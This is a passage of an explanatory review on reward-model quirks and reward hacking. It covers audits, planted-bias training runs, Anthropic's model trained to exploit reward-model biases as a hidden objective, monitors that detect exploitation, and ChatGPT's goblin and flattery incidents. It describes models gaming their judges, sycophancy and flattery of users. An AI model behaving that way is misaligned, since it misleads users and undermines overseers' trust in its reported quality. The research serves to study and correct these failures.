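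Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from Llama-based ones after training on about 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another group still differed markedly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

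### Five reward models and five suspected biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, mostly used questions with correct answers. These can show whether a reward model prefers a worse answer, unlike questions about the greatest thing ever, which have no correct answer. The researchers tested four recent reward models and an older one, DeBERTa. Three of the recent models come from the developer Skywork, which trained them in the same way on different base models.

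The length test used school maths problems. Each had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. The confidence test added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers. In the test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right.

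| Reward model | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is padded | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34 points | −9 points | 63% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 0.6B | −12 points | −31 points | 43% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 8B | −14 points | −23 points | 24% |
| Skywork, on Llama 8B | −8 points | −27 points | 31% |
| AllenAI, on Llama 8B | −25 points | −23 points | 58% |

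DeBERTa did no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was padded. The newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

On a general benchmark, all five models, including the four that penalised padding in maths, tended to give longer answers higher scores. This correlation can't show whether the longer answers were better or the newer models still reward length outside maths.

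Hedging lowered accuracy for every model. A judge might reasonably prefer a direct answer when it is correct, but it should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one. On the maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

A preference for agreement with users is also partly reasonable. The AllenAI model favored agreement almost every time the user was right and 58% of the time when the user was wrong, so its preference depended partly on whether the user was correct. DeBERTa favored agreement about equally often in both cases.

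The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. The effect was largest in DeBERTa, which favoured the last option. In multiple-choice maths, its accuracy varied between positions with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. For the Skywork models on general-knowledge questions, the standard deviation was 2 points or less.

In the last test, which concerned style, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under a given language model than under nine others. Every reward model's scores correlated with this measure, positively for some language models and negatively for others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in strength but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. This evidence is weaker than the rest because nobody rewrote the answers in another style while keeping the content fixed, so a language model whose typical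 answers are better would also produce such a correlation.

### Searching for unknown quirks

Researchers already had reason to suspect all five of these biases. Wang and colleagues automated the search for others. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores. The program tests each feature by rewriting answers. It keeps the features that the reward model favors and a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavors, then generates variations on them and repeats the process.

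They applied it to the table's Llama-based Skywork model, which led a standard leaderboard. As a check, they first tested familiar formatting features. Adding a list made no measurable difference to the average score on a broad mixture of prompts, but it added 2.3 points when users had asked for a how-to guide. That preference is mostly sensible, and an audit that reported only the overall average would have missed it.

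The search also found that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. It found this by luck, after a typo in one sampled answer suggested testing spelling mistakes. The reward model scored those lower, but further variations led to repeated words, then extra spaces, then triple spaces. In the last round of the search, triple spacing added 0.41 points on average, while Claude chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The effect appeared mostly in conversational answers, and not for every topic.

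The reward model showed a more worrying preference when users asked about events that had never happened. It scored answers higher when they quoted a named official without giving a source. When the researchers added invented but plausible details to answers, the score rose by about 2.5 points. On the scale used to fit reward models, that corresponds to a rater choosing the version with invented details about 92% of the time.

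The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from seven of them. On fresh prompts, ten passed strict significance tests showing that the reward model favoured them and that Claude disfavoured them. This is good evidence that the two models disagree, but Claude's preferences can also differ from people's. One of the ten is a suggestion to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, and another is a short checklist for reporting bad behaviour to a platform or the police. A reader could agree with the reward model about either. The researchers removed candidates they thought people would not mind, but they did not check this with a human panel.

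They also tested whether the search misses features by adding a hidden bonus for some, such as section headings. The first step found the feature most reliably when some sampled answers had it and others didn't. It cannot propose a feature that no sampled answer contains, although later variations might reach one. This weakness is tolerable if the concern is what a policy will learn, since a policy is also unlikely to learn what it never produces. Wang and colleagues similarly note that some of their own discoveries may be too far from normal writing for a policy to find.

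### Where the quirks come from

Some quirks begin with the raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that human raters systematically reward sycophantic answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction at once, and that checking whether raters agree would not reveal this. Long shifts, for instance, might make all of them favour answers that are easy to skim.

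When a language model replaces people as the evaluator, the data reflects the model's preferences instead of theirs. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared answers using written principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to its choices still rewarded sycophancy.

Other quirks come from accidents in the comparison data, not from raters' preferences. Raters can reject hateful answers without disliking the names of the groups those answers insult, but a reward model is trained only on which answers lost, so it can learn to penalize the names too. The penalty for padding is probably also an accident. No one wanted a reward model that prefers short wrong answers, and this preference seems to have appeared because developers were trying to stop reward models from favoring padding.

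The remaining source of these preferences is the base model. The evidence for this is strong for agency and communion words, because the researchers used the same comparisons and changed only the base model. Nobody has run that experiment for most other quirks. The origin of the preference for triple spaces is unknown, and sycophancy could come from raters, from comparisons in which the user happened to be right, or from a base model trained on many polite conversations.

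### Arbitrary tastes and rough guides

Many of these preferences are rough guides to quality that fail in particular cases. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is typical. A longer answer often covers more, and a writer who sounds sure often knows the subject. Users are often right, so agreeing with them can be a reasonable guess, as it was for the small model that learned to follow hints in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Even the preference for invented quotations makes some sense, because people who give specific details have usually looked them up, and a reward model cannot check the details.

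The order of the options and the number of spaces between words, by contrast, have no bearing on whether an answer is good, so sensitivity to them is purely a quirk. Preferences for "love" or "freedom" are harder to classify, since neither is the wrong answer. They are a problem because a developer who picks a base model for its price or speed also unintentionally picks a set of values.

A policy trained on a rough guide should improve at first, as it adds missing detail, and get worse only when it starts to pad its answers. That would produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. An arbitrary quirk brings no early gain, though it may also do little damage. Rough guides are also harder to remove. When Fein and colleagues tried a simple repair, they could not stop reward models from agreeing with users' mistakes without also reducing agreement when users were right, or causing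 some other harm.

### Inheritance and sensory bias

A reward model's inherited preferences resemble a sensory bias in that they exist before it is trained on any comparisons and are a by-product of learning a different task, predicting text. The evidence for their origin is also better than biologists can usually get, because Christian and colleagues could test the ancestor, the language model from which a reward model is trained.

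The resemblance is weaker when the policy and the judge share a base model. A sensory bias can explain a preference for an ornament that no male yet has. But Llama's leaning towards "freedom" affects both what it writes and, once a developer has turned it into a reward model, what it scores highly. A policy built on Llama therefore starts out with the feature that a Llama-based judge scores highly, which is closer to shared inheritance. If the policy were built on Gemma instead, a Llama-based judge might push it from "love" towards "freedom", which would look more like the swordtail's case. Christian and colleagues did not train policies to test this.

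Not all quirks follow the base model, either. In the table, the Skywork and AllenAI models on Llama 8B share a base, but padding led to a drop of 8 points for one and 25 for the other, and they agreed with users' mistakes 31% and 58% of the time. On both measures, the Skywork model on Llama is closer to the Qwen-based Skywork model of the same size, which had the same training. Three models are too few to settle the question, but they count against the prediction that judges with the same base will generally share their quirks.

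One possible explanation is that the comparison data contains more information about some features than others. Almost every pair of answers differs in length, so training has many chances to override whatever length the base model preferred. Raters rarely have to choose between love and freedom, so the base model's preference between them may remain. Selection similarly left some preferences unconstrained in Enquist and Arak's simulated networks.

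## Training runs that add or remove a known bias

An audit can find a reward model's quirks, but a policy may pick up only some of them. Researchers can test this by planting a known quirk in a judge, training a policy on the judge's scores and checking whether the policy's answers change to match it. They can also remove a quirk and check whether the answers improve. In the experiments described here, the judge stays the same while the policy trains, so they concern exploitation rather than runaway.

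### How a rewarded feature spreads

The section on audits gave a formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for straying from the starting model. A more convenient form here is

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is now the weight on the penalty, so a larger β means weaker optimisation instead of stronger. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7.

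Suppose a feature appears in 1% of answers, is unrelated to everything else the judge rewards, and earns a bonus of 3β. Its odds start at 1 to 99. Training multiplies them by exp(3), or about 20, so the feature ends up in about 17% of answers. A bonus of 6β would raise that share to about 80%.

Weakening the penalty has the same effect as raising the bonus. As 1/β rises, the feature's frequency *F* changes at the rate

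dF/d(1/β) = Cov(feature, reward)

where the feature counts as 1 if an answer has it and 0 otherwise. This follows from the first formula, because the logarithm of each answer's probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average. Answers that score above average become more common, and so does any feature that tends to appear in them.

For a feature unrelated to the rest of the reward, the covariance is the bonus times *F*(1 − *F*), where *F* is the share of answers with the feature. The feature therefore spreads about 25 times faster when half of the answers have it than when 1% do, and its growth slows again as it becomes universal. A developer who looks only at the start might see almost no growth.

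A gene with a constant advantage spreads in the same way through a population that reproduces asexually. If carriers leave 10% more offspring than others, the odds of carrying the gene grow by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and a gene that starts at 1% reaches 17% after about 31 generations. The term *F*(1 − *F*) corresponds to the heritable variation in Lande's equations, and the bonus corresponds to the force of selection. Soubki and colleagues used the version of the equation for a single training step.

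A useless feature can also spread because it is more common in good answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good and score 3β higher than the rest. Headings appear in 30% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, and don't affect the score. Training raises the share of good answers from 50% to 95%, which raises the share of answers with headings from 20% to 29%. That share can't pass 30%, because equally good answers score the same with or without headings. A feature that raises the score has no such limit. If a feature keeps spreading after the answers have stopped improving, the judge is probably rewarding it.

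The formula describes where ideal training ends, but a real run samples a limited number of answers and often stops early. When a run improves its score in many small steps, taking more steps should have roughly the same effect as weakening the penalty in the formula.

### Planting a quirk in a judge

The small reward models in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments made many errors, and the overoptimisation curves did not show which ones the policy had exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by introducing one known quirk at a time.

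They used a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, as the judge in two separate roles. In one it scored each answer against a rubric, and in the other it only checked whether the answer had a particular feature. The policy's reward was

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

Keeping the two parts separate let the researchers see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus. But the rubric score comes from one language model with its own quirks, so it only approximates the true reward.

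The researchers trained the policy, a much smaller model called Qwen3-4B, on two sets of prompts. VerInstruct asks for answers that follow detailed instructions, and HealthBench covers healthcare. On each set they planted four quirks in separate runs. The lexical quirk favoured certain words, such as forms of "empower" on VerInstruct and the closing phrase "feel free" on HealthBench. The others favoured warm or reassuring phrases (tone), remarks about how well the answer met the request (self-praise) and a rigid three-part structure (format).

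The policy exploited the quirk in six of the eight settings. Wang and colleagues dated the start of the exploitation to the first training step at which roughly a fifth of all answers earned the bonus and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Because the exact thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

| Prompts and planted quirk | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) | Score on a test of the task |
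|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means the feature tended to accompany success. On both sets of prompts, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower odds ratios. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary improvement at the task initially makes some features more common and others less common.

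The covariance formula predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. An odds ratio of 0.53 means answers with self-praise succeeded at most 16 percentage points less often than answers without it. Even if success is worth a full point of reward, self-praise kept a net advantage of about 0.34 points, compared with about 0.52 for the favoured words. From the same starting frequency, self-praise should have taken about one and a half times as long to spread, but its onset came four times as late. Some answers already contained the favoured words before the policy began to exploit them, which may explain part of the difference.

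Six runs are also very few. Three onsets would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and two sets of three would both do so one time in 36. Self-praise came last on both sets of prompts, so something else about self-praise could explain much of the pattern.

The researchers saw no effect when they planted the tone quirk on VerInstruct or the format quirk on HealthBench. They suggest that these features were too rare in answers to those prompts, and that the policy might have learned them with much more training. This fits the formula, since a feature that almost never appears has almost no covariance with the reward. The researchers could test this explanation by teaching the policy a few examples of the feature before repeating the run.

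### What the planted quirks cost

The original Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on the instruction-following test. Training with no planted quirk raised this to 33.3, but all three policies that had exploited a quirk scored below the original. On HealthBench, training with no planted quirk raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies with lexical and tone quirks improved by less, and the one that learned self-praise scored well below the original.

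Self-praise was the slowest quirk to appear and the most damaging on both sets of prompts. These two facts may be related, because a low odds ratio means the feature tends to accompany worse answers. If so, a short trial run could miss a judge's most damaging quirk while finding relatively harmless ones.

The damage was harder to see on Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model compares answers. The VerInstruct policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted quirk. Wang and colleagues suspect that this test's judge has similar biases. Developers who evaluate a policy with a judge that shares the training judge's quirks may mistake exploitation of those quirks for improvement.

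Once exploitation had begun, five of the six features spread quickly. The exception was the three-part format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it used the favoured words every time and included self-praise in 95% of attempts, but it produced the format in only 66%. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the format spread. Under the ideal formula, that increase should make a feature spread more than three times as fast. The formula only reweights answers that the policy can already write, so it leaves out the time a small model needs to learn a difficult pattern.

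Wang and colleagues also tested whether a monitor given no information about the planted quirk could identify from the training logs when it began. Monitors that examined one training step at a time missed three of the six cases. An AI agent that compared early and late answers, then searched the steps between them, found all six, and its estimates of when the quirk began were off by an average of 20 steps. An invitation to ask more questions looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer ends with one.

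### A few hundred altered comparisons

Wang and colleagues wrote their quirks directly into the reward. Quirks can also enter through the comparisons that developers use to fit a reward model, and surprisingly few comparisons are enough. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deleted every comparison that contained bold text or lists from a public set of about 70,000. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, and marked the formatted answer as better.

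They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind. Without any added data, the reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. This rose to 66% when the added pairs made up 0.35% of the data, and to 88% when they made up 0.7%, or no more than about 500 pairs. Even less added data raised the preference for lists, which went from 51% to 71.5% with 0.14%, or no more than about 100 pairs.

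The deletions probably made this easier, because the added pairs all favored bold text or lists and the remaining data contained nothing about either to contradict them. But the planted preferences were no stronger than those ordinary data produces. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the same public data without deleting anything, it preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

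They then trained policies on the scores of the altered reward models. The main runs used a reward model trained on slightly more altered data (0.7% for bold text and 1.4% for lists), so the "under 1%" result applies to the reward model, not to these policies. One method collected all its answers from the starting policy and compared them once. Methods that kept drawing new answers from the policy as it changed produced much more bold text and many more lists. After 20,000 prompts, a policy trained in rounds already used about as much of this formatting as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single batch.

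We would expect this from the covariance formula. When the feature is rare, few comparisons involve it. As it spreads, more of the policy's new answers differ in whether they have it, so more comparisons in each batch can affect how common it becomes. In a fixed batch of old answers, the number of such comparisons stays the same.

Even with the reward model fitted to the cleaned data, the policy learned to use more bold text and lists. The slight remaining preference for bold text may explain some of this increase. Formatting may also have accompanied better answers, as headings did in the worked example.

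### From particular quirks to pleasing the judge

In the experiments so far, policies learned features that their judges rewarded, but a model that Anthropic trained in 2025 also adopted features that nobody had rewarded. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, the study had found 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.

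The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, first by having it imitate examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. They held back the other five, including preferences for Spanish answers that mention a colour and for legal answers that urge the user to report crimes to the police. They also tried to remove every example in which one of those five could have applied.

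Before this training, the model's answers matched the five held-out biases in 17% of the cases where there was an opportunity. Afterwards, they did so in 45%. The figure was 20% both when the researchers left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, and when the model had been trained on the documents but had not yet learned to exploit any biases. To reach 45%, the model needed both the information about what reward models score highly and practice at exploiting it.

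The covariance formula can't explain this on its own, because if the filtering worked, the held-out features never had a chance to earn a reward. The model seems to have learned a more general rule, roughly to do whatever reward models favour, and applied it to cases it had only read about. A further test supports this reading. The researchers gave the model a news article about a new bias and an unrelated question. It was more likely to adopt the bias when the article attributed it to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians. The people in Nakahashi's cultural model, who learn what is popular and dress accordingly, are a better comparison here than peacocks.

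Marks and colleagues found that a few examples of held-out biases had slipped through the filtering, and they could not rule out that these contributed to the result. But in another version they skipped the imitation stage, where those examples were, and the model still learned the general tendency.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When they trained the model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, it began to exploit held-out biases too. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited held-out biases less. They suggest that this drop may be due to faulty filtering, since some examples may have shown the model passing up a chance to exploit a held-out bias. The test with news articles produced only a small and very uncertain effect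 in Llama.

If ordinary training produced this tendency, a policy might adopt quirks that its own judge did not have, just because its training text described judges as having them. These experiments show that this is possible, not that it happens in practice. The researchers invented the biases and explained them in hundreds of thousands of documents. They also had to simulate the reward, because real reward models give lower scores to answers that exploit these biases.

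### Shorter answers and misplaced confidence

Removing a quirk from a judge can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the scores of the Llama-based Skywork reward model described in the section on audits. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

The penalty shortened answers as intended, from an average of 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest one, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. But when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words, its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy. A random correct answer came with higher confidence than a random wrong one 72% of the time with no penalty, but 65%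 of the time with the largest. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them.

Lamparth's team calls this *bias substitution*, meaning that reducing a judge's preference for one feature moves the policy towards another undesirable feature without improving the true reward. According to the team, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so nothing in the reward counteracts this.

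Animal breeders call a similar effect a *correlated response*. If the genes that make hens lay more eggs also tend to make the eggs smaller, a breeder who selects only for number will get smaller eggs. The size of the side effect depends on the genetic covariance between the two traits. The floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes may be another example. Such covariance can also prevent a trait from changing, and Roff suspects this is why his crickets' calling time did not increase.

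The breeding comparison suggests a simpler explanation of the experiment than the word "substitution" implies. By the covariance formula, a penalty on length favours anything that tends to accompany short answers, so confidence could rise even if the reward model did not favour it. Accuracy may also have dropped for a more direct reason, such as the model leaving out details or steps that help it reach the right answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence.

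The penalties were also severe. An extra 100 tokens would have to raise an answer's score by 8 points to be worth writing. On the scale used to fit reward models, that difference corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. A milder correction might therefore have done less harm.

Changing one trait through training does not always change the traits correlated with it. Lamparth's team also examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In the training runs, a length penalty did not significantly change sycophancy, although this correlation suggested that it would increase it.

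### Why an audit can miss the side effects

The same study proves that an audit of a repaired reward model cannot always detect such side effects. An audit scores a fixed set of answers, whereas training moves a policy towards new ones. The answers the policy ends up giving depend partly on which features occur together in the starting policy's answers.

A simplified version of the argument uses two features, length and confidence. Suppose both follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model gives a bonus of β for each unit of length. Removing that bonus makes the trained policy's answers one unit shorter on average. Average confidence rises by half a unit if the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers is −0.5, doesn't change if the correlation is zero, and falls by half a unit if it is +0.5. The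 reward model is the same in all three cases, so an audit on a fixed collection of answers gives the same result each time.

The full proof describes four starting policies and a single repair. The repair works on the first policy without side effects. It improves the true reward of the second but also changes an unwanted feature. It fails on the third by replacing one bias with another, and on the fourth by overcorrecting, which lowers the true reward without changing any other unwanted feature. No statistic calculated from the audit answers can distinguish the four policies, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer.

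This shows that audits can miss the difference, but not that they usually do. It also depends on the audit answers coming from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in most public benchmarks. An auditor who collected answers from that policy could at least measure which features occur together in them.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that researchers can tell the outcomes apart by training one policy before the repair and another after it, then comparing the policies' true reward and their other unwanted features. This result has limited practical use because developers find true reward hard to measure, and the comparison covers only the unwanted features that somebody thought to list.

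A published correction for length shows how the problem can arise in practice. The method fits a smooth curve to the relationship between reward and length across many prompts, then subtracts it. Lamparth's team tried it on five reward models, and on one set of general prompts it reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy's answers are judged against other answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias. In one test on maths problems, choosing the answer with the highest corrected score gave 3.6 points lower accuracy than choosing by the original score.

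Lamparth's team also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five led to a lower true reward in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when the team retested the method. Another twelve measured an improvement in the resulting policies but did not check a full set of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the true reward. None checked whether the policies became overconfident. Many of these methods may still work well, since the missing evidence does not show that they failed.

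### The case for targeted repairs

One alternative to correcting individual quirks is to strengthen the general penalty for straying from the starting model, but this also gives up some of the benefit of training. In the earlier example, training raised a feature with a bonus of 3β from 1% to 17% of answers, and raised good answers from 50% to 95%. Doubling the penalty would limit the feature to about 4%, but good answers would reach only 82%. Removing only the bonus would leave the feature at 1% and good answers at 95%.

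Fein and colleagues tried to make repairs of this kind inside the reward model. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. To find how it represents length, they took correct answers to maths problems in short and padded versions, averaged the numbers for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, called a *probe*, is a direction in the space of these numbers. If **p** is that direction, scaled to length 1, and **h** is the representation of a new answer, the repair replaces **h** with

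**h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

The method removes the part of the representation that lies along the probe and leaves the rest. The reward model then scores what remains, so nobody has to retrain it or work out the exact relationship between length and score.

The repair greatly reduced the effect of padding in all five reward models from the audit, whether padding had raised or lowered their scores. A similar probe for hedging reduced the models' penalty for uncertain answers. After the repair, a reward model still scored a direct answer above a hedged one on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, but it now scored the hedged one higher on questions where it had ranked them wrongly. A sensible judge would do roughly the same. Applying the probes for length, hedging and answer order together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

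These repairs can also remove useful information. In one test, the researchers labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured how a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with getting the question right. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The same repair lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model, although applying the repair at half strength did no harm. The unsuccessful sycophancy repair described in the section on audits also used a probe, and the direction it removed also carried useful information.

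Another approach is to separate a preference from quality while training the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to produce two scores that together predicted which answer people would choose. They discouraged the first from tracking the amount of bold text or the number of list items, encouraged the second to track them, and then discarded the second. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Deleting every comparison that contained such formatting also removed the preferences, but it eliminated 57% of the data and lowered accuracy by about 4 to 8 points in every category they tested.

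The results for probes are encouraging, but they come from a mild form of optimisation, in which Fein and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and the repaired reward model choose one. On maths problems, the repair reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On general prompts, a length-adjusted comparison favoured the repaired version for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both this study and *Reward Bias Substitution*, so the repair and the main reason for doubting such repairs come from largely the same group.

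Choosing among 64 answers is unlikely to expose a reward model's preference for something rare. A feature that appears in one answer in a hundred will turn up among 64 answers about 47% of the time, but one that appears in one in ten thousand will turn up less than 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples far more answers and can reinforce a rare feature once it appears. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a repair with at least two different starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy. Running these checks with short training runs would be a harder test of the probes than choosing among finished answers.

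## Incidents in deployed chatbots

Researchers know which quirk they planted in a controlled training run, but a developer who finds a strange habit in a widely used chatbot has to work backwards to its cause, and has often made several other changes as well. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such investigations, one into a habit of mentioning goblins and one into flattery.

### How the goblins spread

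In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI searched the model's outputs for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

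Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy", whose instructions were to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which makes goblin mentions about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

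OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward signal specific to it. Investigators compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task, and this reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting tests described in the section on audits, because outputs that mention these creatures are probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI designed the reward to favour playfulness. The 76.2% figure also doesn't show how much higher those outputs scored.

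The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But as creature words became more common in answers with those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. For example, if mentions tripled from 3% to 9% of Nerdy answers, they might have tripled from 0.04% to 0.12% of the rest. Creature words stayed rare in answers without the instructions, but those answers made up nearly all of ChatGPT's responses.

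The habit could then spread in a second way, because developers often use a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as overused words, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

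As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures in Codex, its coding tool, unless they were clearly relevant. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) quotes a report that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. ChatGPT had recently blamed a problem on a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie" during a long conversation with the TidBITS writer about a presentation. A single conversation can't show how common the habit still was.

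OpenAI's figures stop at GPT-5.5, so they don't show whether the habit disappeared in models trained without the reward. Even if later models never mentioned goblins, it would be hard to know why, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time.

### Why a habit escapes its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of this spread in small models. They used imitation rather than reinforcement learning to teach the models to mention goblins, and they varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). One prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions.

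When Zhao and colleagues trained a model under one of three personas, it mentioned goblins in an average of 64% of answers under that persona and 0.4% under other prompts. The habit spread much further when they trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". In Qwen3-4B, goblins appeared in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. They suggest that a model has a default persona that influences all the others, so a habit learned close to the default spreads widely.

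A model's training history also mattered. A model first taught about goblins with no system prompt mentioned them in 46% of answers under other prompts. Further training under a persona raised that to 68%, whereas the same training had barely affected other prompts in a model with no goblin history. This suggests that recycled data could have made OpenAI's problem worse by moving the habit into the default persona, if some of the creature-filled examples came without Nerdy instructions. OpenAI did not say how many examples lacked those instructions.

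The same study suggests that an instruction may not fully remove a trained behavior. A model trained to accept harmful requests accepted all of them with no system prompt, and still accepted 26% when the prompt told it to refuse them. A KL penalty on changes to the model's answers without a system prompt, where the developer wants no change, was more promising. With this penalty, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that mentioned goblins fell from 39% to 4.5% under other prompts, but stayed at about 60% under the prompt used in training.

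### Growth without a change in taste

The feedback loop in OpenAI's explanation runs from the policy's outputs to the next policy's training data. The term suggests runaway selection, but the loop doesn't pass through the judge. In biological terms, the males pass on longer tails while the hens' preference stays the same.

A judge's fixed preference can still make a feature spread faster as it becomes more common, until about half of answers have it. Suppose each generation of models starts from the last one's outputs, and the preference triples the odds each time that an answer mentions a goblin. If 1% of answers mentioned goblins at first, the share would rise to 2.9%, then 8.3%, 21% and 45%. In Lande's model, increases that keep growing are a sign of runaway, but here they occur without any change in the judge's preference.

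The evidence therefore fits exploitation, followed by transfer to other prompts and inheritance through recycled data. OpenAI reported that the Nerdy reward scored creature words higher, but not that this bias grew stronger. It may have grown if, for instance, OpenAI refitted the reward between models using goblin-filled outputs. The refitted reward could then have scored goblins as a normal part of a nerdy answer.

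If OpenAI kept each version of the reward, it could run the re-marking test described earlier on answers from before GPT-5.1, with and without a creature word. Runaway selection would be the better explanation if the preference for creature words grew from version to version but stayed level in a comparison reward refitted equally often to outputs without creatures.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The earlier incident was shorter and more serious. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

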